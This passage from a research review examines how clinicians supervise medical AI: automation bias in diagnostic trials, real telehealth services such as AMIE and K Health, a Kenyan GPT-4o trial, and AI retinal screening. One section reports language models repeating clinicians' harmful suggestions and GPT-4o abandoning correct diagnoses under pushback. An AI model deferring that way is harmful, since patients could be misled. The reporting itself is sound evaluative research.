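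Physicians relied on CORA more when they thought a cited source supported its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When CORA was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's answer, and in 23 of 25 if they did not. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves. Physicians already convinced by a wrong answer may have read its source more generously, so the citation may not have changed their minds.

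### Planted errors and everyday ones

A health service would not buy an AI that is wrong in half of its cases, as the one in the Pakistani trial was. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists assessed lung samples with and without an AI that made errors at its natural rate. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 32 observations, and in 12 of these the pathologist had adopted the AI's error, by the researchers' strict definition.

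That total is reassuringly low, but the pathologists still adopted one in ten of the AI's wrong predictions. The comparable figure for CORA is 17 in 92, or 18%. The total in the pathology trial is low in large part because the AI was accurate, and only partly because the pathologists caught its errors. It is also unclear in which direction the artificial error rate skews the results of the other trials, since frequent errors may make physicians more alert and a reliable AI may make them complacent.

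*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an online experiment in which wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon an initially correct assessment about 7% of the time. They relied on the AI more under time pressure. A remote reviewer with a long queue works under similar pressure.

The kind of error also affects whether a reviewer notices it. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be harder to spot than wrong statements, such as a wrong diagnosis planted in a written case, because a wrong statement is visible on the page.

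Evidence from ordinary care is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's output with those of physicians who had not, and a classifier could barely distinguish them. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the output wholesale, but it does not show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

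### Does experience protect?

Image reading provides the starkest comparison of novices and experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced.

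In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that wrong AI suggestions about photographs of skin disease barely affected 153 primary care physicians, while 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more. The physicians' results seem to contradict the mammogram study, but their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so a wrong suggestion could hardly make them less accurate. The mammogram readers were much more accurate to begin with, which makes their results the better guide to how much wrong advice can mislead an expert. Experience seems to help in both studies, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were still wrong.

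### Strep throat by telehealth

One of the few experiments set in remote care concerns streptococcal sore throat, the illness presumed in the Norwegian case. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) recruited 121 American telehealth providers (48 physicians, the rest physician assistants or nurse practitioners). Each judged eight patients from a short description and a photograph of the throat. For the first four, they used the modified Centor score, a standard rule based on age and symptoms. For the other four, they used a mock-up of an AI that gave a positive or negative answer with one of three kinds of explanation: its accuracy statistics, the contribution of each visible sign to the answer, or images of similar throats.

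The providers identified 10% of the strep cases with the Centor score and 60% to 62% with the AI. This comparison is biased toward the AI because the Centor score put the chance of strep at only 11% to 17% even for patients who had it, so a provider who accepted that estimate would have called them negative. The Centor cases also always came first.

Although predictions improved, trust fell from 4.95 on a seven-point scale for the Centor score to 4.65 with accuracy statistics and 4.62 with the contributions of each sign. The share of strep-free patients for whom providers wanted a confirmatory test rose from 0.30 to 0.45 and 0.51, respectively. When providers were shown similar throats, trust was 4.82 and the share was 0.40, and neither differed significantly from the values for the Centor score.

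The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment cannot show whether providers would catch an error, but it does measure how often they rejected correct advice. Their answers matched the AI's in 63% to 76% of cases, so they rejected its advice in the other 24% to 37%. If a reviewer rejected correct advice that often, the AI would have to be wrong in at least 19% of cases before review could correct more errors than it introduced, even if the reviewer caught every error. Reviewers may well reject correct advice less often in practice, because some of the cases had misleading visual signs and each provider had only four cases to get used to the AI.

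Similarly, the extra tests look wasteful only because the AI made no mistakes. When the AI can make mistakes, a throat swab is a check that does not depend on anyone's judgement of a photograph. The swab is easy to do at a clinic with a test kit and a nurse, but much harder if the patient has to travel for it.

### When the clinician misleads the AI

Errors can also pass from the clinician to the AI. Everett and colleagues noticed this in a sample of 58 cases from their trial. When the AI went second and had seen the physician's answer, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases, although it was told to analyse the case independently. The figure was 3% when the AI went first.

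*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how clinician input affects AI diagnoses, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions of eight language models. The researchers ran each case with no clinician input, with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading list that left out the correct diagnosis. On average, expert input raised the share of runs in which the AI listed the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, and misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points. The gain is partly an artefact, because the AI could repeat the correct diagnosis from the expert's list. The loss from misleading input ranged from almost nothing for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

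The misleading input also included actions that could harm the patient, and clinicians had rated how severe the harm might be. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal actions at least once in 20 runs. Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%.

Arguing with the AI does not reliably show who is right. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct one 97% of the time. Versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering did so only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction in only 26% to 28% of cases. GPT-4o's agreement therefore does almost nothing to confirm a clinician's diagnosis, and if these GPT-5 versions disagree, that is only weak evidence that the clinician is wrong.

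All of these conversations were simulations, so nobody measured what a physician would have done next, but the same effect could mislead a remote reviewer. If a nurse types that a child probably has a viral infection and the AI then lists viral infection first, the reviewer appears to have two opinions in agreement, when the AI may only be repeating the nurse's. A service can guard against this by having the AI produce its list before anyone enters a suspected diagnosis, and by showing the reviewer which came first.

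### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking clinicians to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's advice is the most obvious remedy, but its measured benefit is small. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned the order and found no clear difference in physicians' final accuracy. Seeing the AI first made physicians more deferential, with the largest increase (19 percentage points) when a language model explained the answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as the weak point in physicians' resilience. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made no significant difference to the overall score, and physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI in that trial was usually right, which favours seeing its advice early. CORA's users all answered first, but they still gave up their correct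 answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. Recording a first opinion also lets a service count how often reviewers abandon correct answers after seeing the AI's advice.

Showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty has better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained to use AI assessed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. The traffic light may work less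 well on real errors than on planted ones, because the rating models can make the same mistakes as the model they rate.

Hiding doubtful predictions worked less well. Jabbour and colleagues had their AI withhold its wrong predictions and tell clinicians that it was deferring to them. Clinicians' accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when they saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI. Unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians missed 42% of needed treatments, the same share as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no working system could do. For a remote service, it might be safer to require the reviewer to record a decision on each withheld condition.

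Telling the AI that the clinician is uncertain can also help. In the simulations by Lopez and colleagues, misleading input caused GPT-5 to miss diagnoses. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident recovered those diagnoses without reducing the benefit of expert input. The statement was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions, which GPT-5 continued to repeat.

In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including its limitations. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course reduced the damage. Jabbour and colleagues found that wrong advice lowered scores by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 12 points among the others. The experienced users were also more likely to be physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain even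 this small difference.

A service could use the planted-error design in daily work by adding cases with a known wrong assessment to the reviewer's queue, without letting them reach a patient, and counting how many the reviewer catches. The trials described here planted errors to measure clinicians, not to make them more careful, so they provide no estimate of how much this practice would improve detection. Measuring a reviewer's detection rate precisely also takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 has a detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. With 60 caught out of 100, it narrows to about 50% to 69%.

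Adding a second reader takes more staff, but the benefit is clearer, since the tie-breaking rule that Berger and colleagues tested raised overall accuracy. The rule needed an average of 1.33 people per case in one of their skin cancer datasets and 1.35 in the other. A service handling 1,000 such cases a year would need a second clinician for roughly 340 of them.

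## Telehealth services and clinics where physicians supervise AI

A few services have had physicians supervise AI in the care of real patients, mostly in American cities or online. Unlike in simulations and written cases, a reviewer's mistake in these services can harm someone. The services' records show what supervisors correct in practice, but seldom whether the physician or the AI was right.

### What the Boston supervisors corrected

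At the Boston clinic, a physician watched each of AMIE's 100 text chats on a shared screen. The supervisors never stopped a chat, but they commented to the patient in three. In one, AMIE gave a future date for an operation that had already taken place, and the supervisor corrected the error. In another, the supervisor clarified the patient's symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. In the third, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care.

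Two of the three remarks concerned urgency, and none changed a diagnosis. But the number of remarks is a poor guide to how often the AI was wrong. Brodeur and colleagues report that AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 patients (56%), and that its list omitted the final diagnosis in 10. Supervisors had little reason to dispute an entry, because AMIE presented its list as possibilities to discuss at the coming appointment.

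The patient's doctor was supposed to provide a second check by reading the transcript and summary before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they said they had not had a chance to read either. AMIE ran separately from the clinic's record system, and research staff had to email each transcript. This did little harm in Boston because the patient was about to see a doctor anyway. In a store-and-forward service, if the record arrives late or goes unread, no doctor reviews the case.

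Doctors who had read the record found it helpful in 75% of 44 surveys, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. The three physicians who later took the final diagnoses from the charts had not seen AMIE's output, but its list may already have influenced the charts. AMIE's accuracy stayed high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though it tended to be higher among the 52 without such a test. This difference could have arisen because doctors followed AMIE's suggestions, or because the complaints that needed no test were easier to diagnose.

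Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the doctors', without knowing the source of each. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison was uneven because the doctors could examine the patient and read the full medical record, and they also had AMIE's chat. Practicality matters in remote regions, where a scan may require a day's travel.

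AMIE's confidence would have been little use for choosing which cases to review. It rose as conversations went on, whether or not the list of possible diagnoses was right, and Brodeur and colleagues found no association between confidence and accuracy.

### Who could take part

The Boston patients were easier to serve than many patients in a remote district would be. Emergencies were screened out beforehand, and AMIE referred nobody to emergency care, so the study did not test whether it can handle a real emergency safely. Participants also had to speak English as their main language and use the clinic's online portal. They had to own a laptop or desktop computer so that the supervisor could see the screen, which excluded people who had only a phone.

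Even after this selection, 14 of the 114 people who began the study did not complete it. Seven had technical problems or departed from the protocol, and the system failed for five. The other two wanted help with an excluded problem (one related to pregnancy, the other to mental health), although they had given a different reason when booking. A service that screens patients by the complaint they give when booking will admit some patients it meant to exclude.

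Participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60. Supervisors said older patients often needed more time because they typed slowly and had longer medical histories. Supervisors also had to help some patients with logins, microphones and screen sharing. A nurse or health worker beside the patient could take over much of this work.

Alphabet funded the study, which took place at a large urban teaching practice. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE improves on ordinary care.

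### AI advice and physicians' final decisions

Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic, allows a direct comparison between an AI's advice and what physicians then decided. The clinic is a joint venture between the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai and the technology company K Health. Its AI asks the patient about 25 questions in five minutes, consults the medical record and proposes a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

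*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler et al., 2025) examined 461 of these visits from June and July 2024. The AI and the physician agreed on every point in 56.8% of them. Four experienced physicians served as adjudicators and scored every visit with a disagreement, plus a sample of the others. The adjudicators rated the AI's advice as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' final advice as optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's advice and 4.6% of the physicians' as potentially harmful.

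The error model from earlier in the report can be applied using the published scores. The table counts optimal and reasonable advice as acceptable, and inadequate or potentially harmful advice as unacceptable.

| | Physician's advice acceptable | Physician's advice unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice acceptable | 70.9% | 15.2% |
| AI's advice unacceptable | 8.3% | 5.4% |

The AI's advice was unacceptable in about 14% of visits. The physicians gave acceptable advice in 61% of those visits, a respectable *d*. But they gave unacceptable advice in 18% of the visits where the AI's advice was acceptable. At that *f*, even physicians who corrected every AI error would give unacceptable advice more often than the AI. With the same *d*, they would have needed an *f* below about 10% to do better than the AI.

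Physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's advice, and the researchers do not know how often they did, so some of the 18% may come from physicians who never saw the advice rather than from overrides. The comparison is therefore closer to two opinions on the same patient than to a test of physicians reviewing AI advice. The result might have been different if the screen had shown the advice without scrolling.

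The AI's and physicians' most serious errors tended to occur in the same visits. By the study's weighted counts, the AI's advice was potentially harmful in about 13 visits, the physicians' in about 21, and both in about 8. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one visit. The physicians may have followed bad advice, or both may have lacked the same information. The study cannot show which explanation is right, but either would make physician review less likely to catch harmful AI advice.

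### What each did better

Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the AI's net lead. Adjudicators preferred the AI's advice in 40.8% of urinary visits and the physician's in 9.2%. The gap was smaller for respiratory complaints, at 15.9% to 11.7%, and there was none for vaginal complaints. Guidelines for urinary infections are fairly explicit about when to order a urine culture, and physicians sometimes treated patients without ordering one.

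The adjudicators gave reasons for 111 visits in which the two sets of advice differed in quality and at least one set was unacceptable. When they preferred the AI's advice, it was usually because the physician had left out a test, treated without justification, departed from guidelines, or failed to send the patient for in-person care. In 4.4% of the 111 visits, the physician had overlooked a red flag or risk factor, such as eye pain in a contact lens wearer.

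Physicians did better when the video call revealed something new. In 6.2% of the 111 visits, the patient's account had changed since the questionnaire or contradicted it. In another 4.4%, the physician saw something that did not fit the AI's diagnosis, such as a patch of blood on the white of the eye. Physicians also avoided unnecessary emergency referrals in 8.0%. Where an emergency referral means a helicopter, the scores may understate the value of avoiding an unnecessary one.

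This division of strengths supports giving the live reviewer a narrower job. The AI's advice could serve as a checklist of tests and red flags, while the physician focuses on whether the history is still accurate and whether the patient's appearance matches the record. Ba Srada and colleagues similarly suggest using AI as a safety net for omissions, but note that no study in their review tested this.

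### The missing cases and the missing blindfold

The 77.1% figure describes favourable cases. Zeltzer and colleagues included only complaints for which earlier work had shown the AI to be accurate. They also excluded 133 of the 639 visits with complete records because the AI's confidence was low. In those visits, the AI could not clearly determine whether the patient needed an emergency department, and its only recommendation was that the physician consider an emergency department visit.

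Letting the AI withhold advice is sensible, but excluding the visits where it did so makes its results look better. Of the advice it gave, 77.1% was optimal, but the share falls to about 61% if each withheld case counts as a failure. That count is harsh, since leaving a doubtful case to the physician may be the right decision. Still, a remote service most needs a good reviewer for these patients, and the study did not measure how well physicians handled them.

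The adjudicators also knew which advice came from the AI, because its format was different and the researchers did not disguise it. Agreement between adjudicators was good overall (kappa 0.76), but more than half of the visits with a disagreement needed a third adjudicator. Nobody followed the patients to see who recovered, so the standard for judging the advice was expert opinion.

K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted the data and took part in the adjudication. The academic and hospital researchers kept control of the interpretation, which offers some protection against bias, but an adjudicator who knew the source of the advice may still have given the AI the benefit of the doubt. Repeating the study with outside adjudicators and all advice in the same format would be a fairly cheap way to test for this.

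### Agreement in 102,059 visits

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger study of K Health's software, but its size does not make up for its weak standard for judging accuracy. It examined 102,059 visits to a virtual practice that operated in 48 American states. The AI interviewed each patient and gave the clinician a list of up to five diagnoses. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the AI's top diagnosis in 60.9%.

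The clinicians saw the list before they decided, so the 84.2% reflects both the AI's accuracy and its influence on them, and does not separate the two. Agreement also varied by complaint. For burning urination, the clinician chose the AI's first diagnosis in 91.4% of visits. For sore throat, the figure was 39.1%, although the clinician's diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 88.1% of visits.

To test for over-reliance, the researchers had three clinicians judge 220 of the cases without seeing the AI's list or the first clinician's diagnosis. They reached a consensus in 128 cases, and the AI's list included the consensus diagnosis every time. This is better evidence than the 84.2%, but it covers the cases on which clinicians find it easy to agree and leaves out the 92 without a consensus. The three clinicians also worked from the AI's interview, so they could not know how a patient would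 have answered a question the AI never asked.

Kueper (2023), in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, draws attention to the cases left out of the headline figure. The researchers excluded 9,946 visits that ended without a specific diagnosis and 5,790 that ended with more than one. These include some of the patients for whom a second opinion would be most useful. The AI never suggested 12 of the 71 less common diagnoses. Its model covered 156 conditions, while clinicians recorded 992 different diagnoses. A reviewer who only chooses from the AI's list will miss any condition that the AI cannot suggest.

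The largest gap in supervision came before any clinician was involved. Of the 490,705 people who finished the AI interview, 372,910 saw a list of possible conditions and did not go on to a visit, so physician supervision reached fewer than one in four. Some of those who stopped at the list may have been curious or already recovering, but others may have been falsely reassured by it. Requiring a physician to approve the list before patients see it would prevent this.

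### When supervisors step back

An open question in the Utah pilots is how many cases physicians should supervise before oversight is reduced. In Nolla Health's acne service, physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions, then review later ones after the fact, and finally check weekly samples, a process similar to the one for Doctronic's prescription renewals.

A clean record over 100 cases is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If one prescription in 100 is unsafe and physicians recognise every unsafe one, they will still find none among the first 100 about 37% of the time. With 250 cases, the minimum for each of Doctronic's groups of medicines, the chance of a clean record falls to 8%. If physicians recognise only 60% of unsafe prescriptions, the chance of a clean record over 100 cases rises to 55%. Nolla's narrow task and fixed exclusions should keep the true rate of harm low, but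 the 100 approvals alone cannot establish that it is.

An early record may also no longer apply after the company changes its AI. During the 2023 study, K Health retrained its model for six urinary and genital conditions in women. Average agreement with clinicians rose from 96.6% to 98.0%. That average doesn't show that agreement on one of the six, vulvovaginitis (inflammation of the vulva and vagina), fell from 96.3% to 79.8%, according to Zeltzer and colleagues.

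The Boston researchers switched AMIE to a faster Gemini model after 50 conversations because of delays, so the clean record of 100 conversations covers two versions. A regulator that relaxes supervision after a set number of cases could restart the count whenever the model changes substantially. The most useful results from such pilots would be which prescriptions physicians changed, why they changed them, and what happened to the patients, since an agreement rate includes none of this.

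### Advice to clinicians in Africa

Some remote reviewers advise a clinician who is with the patient. For *International Telemedicine Program* (2026), Hart took 50 written cases that African clinicians had sent to volunteer physicians in the United States through a store-and-forward service. Hart entered the cases into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and compared its answers with the volunteers'.

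| Element present in the answer | AI | Volunteer physicians |
|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses or a working diagnosis | 82% | 24% |
| Next diagnostic steps | 100% | 84% |
| Immediate treatment | 100% | 58% |
| Red flags | 52% | 8% |
| Follow-up concerns | 74% | 18% |

Hart checked only whether each element was present, so an answer with five wrong diagnoses would have scored the same as one with five right ones. The volunteers' short replies may sometimes have been appropriate, since seven clinicians had asked only whether their first assessment was right. But 34 had asked for a wider range of possible diagnoses, and many of them must have received no explicit list.

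The most worrying gap is that volunteers named red flags, the changes that should prompt a transfer, in only 4 of 50 answers. The clinician on site needs to know these signs because a volunteer thousands of kilometres away cannot watch the patient for them. A standard reply form with a space for red flags might close much of that gap without any AI.

The volunteers never saw the AI's answers, so the series does not show how well they would have supervised it. Hart proposes a hybrid in which the AI makes the assessment complete and the physician adds local judgement. Testing this hybrid would require knowing what was wrong with each patient, which the clinician on site may be able to report weeks later.

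### An AI that checks the clinician

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a large Kenyan trial that reversed the roles, with AI checking clinicians who saw patients in person. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. As those in the AI group typed their notes, GPT-4o reviewed the entries and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officers could accept or ignore.

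Unlike the American studies, the trial measured patient outcomes. Research assistants who did not know which group patients were in telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

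The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients were in the AI group and 24 in the other. The researchers estimate that the AI's true effect is between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

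The AI improved the clinicians' notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports this improvement, but the AI did not clearly reduce treatment failure over two weeks.

Clinicians' responses to the red signals suggest one reason. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these signals and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision justified in only 28.4%. An AI in this role can prevent an error only if it detects the error and the clinician acts on the warning. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement, as would be usual in routine care.

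Having a health worker consult an AI and make the final decision suits a remote clinic that has a trained health worker but no doctor. The worker can examine the patient in person and doesn't have to wait for a distant reviewer. In the trial, consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and the AI cost about four US cents per patient. But no doctor is there to help when neither the worker nor the AI knows enough. The trial's clinics were urban and private, with regular audits and feedback. A rural clinic with weaker support might gain more from the AI or find it harder to act on the advice.

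### How certain the evidence is

Ba Srada and colleagues used GRADE, a standard system for rating confidence in a body of research, to assess the evidence on AI that assists clinicians in remote consultations with adults. Certainty was low for improvements in diagnosis and very low for effects on referrals, tests and clinicians' confidence. A low rating means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, not that the AI is ineffective.

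The six studies reviewed by Ba Srada and colleagues included the two K Health cohorts and Hart's series, but not the Boston study or the Kenyan trial. One cohort supplied 102,059 of the review's 102,900 encounters or scenarios, and its main result was agreement between clinicians and an AI whose suggestions they had already seen. The reviewers rated both cohorts at serious risk of bias. No study showed that AI reduced unnecessary referrals, which matters where each referral means a long journey.

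The review also has weaknesses. One person screened the studies, extracted the data and judged the risk of bias, and the team registered the review only after finishing it. Its searches produced just 31 records, so it may have missed relevant work. Still, its low ratings fit the visible flaws in the individual studies.

Ba Srada and colleagues recommend that future studies separately record each patient's AI advice, the clinician's decision without it, the clinician's decision after seeing it, and an independently established diagnosis. Researchers could then calculate how often reviewers correct an AI and how often they wrongly overrule it. A registered randomised trial in El Salvador is comparing telemedicine with and without AI, and diagnostic accuracy is one of its outcomes.

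## Rural screening programmes where specialists check AI image readings

Images suit remote review better than consultations do. A specialist a thousand kilometres away sees the same photograph of an eye as one in the next room, whereas the reviewer of a consultation depends on what the AI asked and how the patient answered. The quality of an image review therefore depends mostly on the person taking the photograph. Images also make review easier to study, because researchers can show the same picture to the AI, the specialist and an independent panel.

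The main example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina at the back of the eye. The disease causes few symptoms at first but can end in blindness, so guidelines typically recommend a check every year or two. Graders sort photographs of the retina into five levels: no disease, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, in which fragile new vessels grow. Programmes usually call moderate or worse disease "referable" and send these patients to an ophthalmologist (a specialist eye doctor). Many also refer patients with macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

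### From photograph to referral

In 2024, the Australian eye service Lions Outback Vision sent a van to nine communities in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. Li, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025) describe each step of the screening in *Implementation of A New, Mobile Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Model Incorporating Artificial Intelligence*. The driver, a research officer with no health qualification, tests the patient's sight and photographs both eyes, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. The camera uploads the pictures over a satellite link, and AI software grades them while the patient waits. The officer then explains the report, agrees a follow-up plan and sends a copy of the report to the patient's usual clinic.

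The human check takes place during the same visit. According to *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), which covers the same service, an on-call doctor reviewed the images whenever the screener was not a clinician. Patients with referable disease could talk to a doctor by telehealth on the spot. This process depends on working equipment, and the van's internet connection sometimes failed. One camera broke down, probably because of the rough roads.

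Li and colleagues report that the van screened 11 times as many people as the cameras in local clinics had in the same months of 2023. That baseline was very low, as the clinic cameras had reached only 23 people in all of 2022. Trained staff kept leaving, and patients had to come back for their results. The Lions Eye Institute, the service's parent organisation, later reported a 17-fold increase. The AI's instant results probably helped, but the service also phoned overdue patients, worked with Aboriginal elders and offered free reading glasses. The medical magazine Medicus reports that general practices are now starting to install the system.

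### Three ways to divide the grading

A programme can let the AI grade alone, have people grade every photograph, or have people check only the photographs the AI flags. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 economic studies, one of which modelled all three designs for Singapore's national programme. The table applies that model's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients, assuming that 100 have referable disease and every photograph is readable.

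| Design | Patients whose photographs people read | Patients with disease referred | Patients with disease missed | False alarms referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 90 | 10 | 164 |
| People alone | 1,000 | 90 | 10 | 7 |
| AI first, people check positives | 254 | 90 | 10 | 4 |

Having specialists check the AI's positive readings removes 160 of its 164 false alarms, each of which could have meant a long, unnecessary journey. It also cuts the specialists' reading by three-quarters. But it doesn't find the ten patients the AI missed, because nobody rechecked the photographs it graded as normal. Finding them would require reading the photographs of all 746 patients the AI cleared, or about 75 patients for each one missed.

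Checkers can also wrongly clear patients whom the AI had found. If the AI flags a share *s* of the people with disease, and the checker confirms a share *h* of those, together they find *s* × *h*. Since *h* cannot exceed 1, checking positives cannot raise sensitivity. The Singapore model in effect sets *h* at 1, which is generous. In a Thai model from the same review, human graders have a sensitivity of 73.7%. If checkers confirmed only that share of the 90 patients the AI found, they would wrongly clear 24, and the programme would miss 34 patients instead of ten. In the programme's records, these 24 patients would look the same as false alarms that the checkers had rightly removed.

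Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated the positives-only design with 6,904 photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had already graded every photograph, so the researchers could work out what each would have missed by reading only the photographs the AI marked positive. For diabetic retinopathy, the design would have cut the specialists' reading to about 8% of the photographs and lowered their average sensitivity from 91.7% to 88.4%. The published percentages imply that each specialist had caught 417 cases and that the AI filter would have hidden 15 of them. The study excluded photographs too poor to grade, so its results may not carry over to a rural clinic.

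Results from Navarra, Spain, suggest that screening programmes would miss little disease if nobody checked the photographs that an AI graded as negative. GPs there graded every patient's photographs with an AI's help. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports that the GPs referred 14.6% of 22,962 screenings, whereas the AI alone would have referred 26.9%. The GPs found no case of sight-threatening disease that the AI had missed. The researchers conclude that the AI could do the first grading alone, which would cut the number of times someone views a set of photographs from 26,318 to 6,125. However, because the GPs had the AI's help, automation bias may have kept them from noticing cases it missed.

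Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested several AI systems as a replacement for the first human grader in England's national screening programme (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*). The systems had high sensitivity for medium- and high-risk disease, and the researchers favour using them to choose which photographs people grade.

The accuracy of human grading depends on who does it. In Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, a nurse or optometrist grades first and refers patients with moderate or worse disease to an ophthalmologist. For *Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway* (2026), Krogh, Agledahl and colleagues had an ophthalmologist independently grade all 300 study patients. The first graders identified 98 of the 100 patients with referable disease and correctly cleared 198 of the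 200 without it. In an Australian model reviewed by Leigh and colleagues, the assumed sensitivity is only 56% for GPs and 73% for optometrists. A region that could hire graders as good as Finnmark's would have less to gain from AI, although two-thirds of the Finnmark patients had waited too long for their appointment because the clinic lacked capacity.

### Accuracy in the field

The Pilbara comparison tested three AI systems on 188 photographs from 94 people, 70% of whom were First Nations Australians. Google's ARDA detected referable disease in all 39 affected photographs, with a specificity of 94.8%. Thirona's RetCAD detected it in 37 of the 38 it could grade, with a specificity of 97.0%, and EyRIS's SELENA+ in 33 of the 36 it could grade, with a specificity of 80.8%. On the same patients and camera model, SELENA+ produced 24 false positives and RetCAD four. SELENA+ was trained largely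 on photographs of Chinese people in Singapore, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference. A programme that chose its AI on published accuracy alone could send many more people without referable disease on long journeys than it expected.

The results are imprecise because only 23 people in the sample had referable disease, and ARDA graded the photographs after the visits. The two Pilbara papers are also hard to reconcile. Both cover February to August 2024, but Li and colleagues list only 44 photographs from the table-mounted camera, none with referable disease, while the comparison includes 188 from that model. The comparison also omits how often the on-call doctor changed an AI result, which would have been the most direct measure of what the review achieved.

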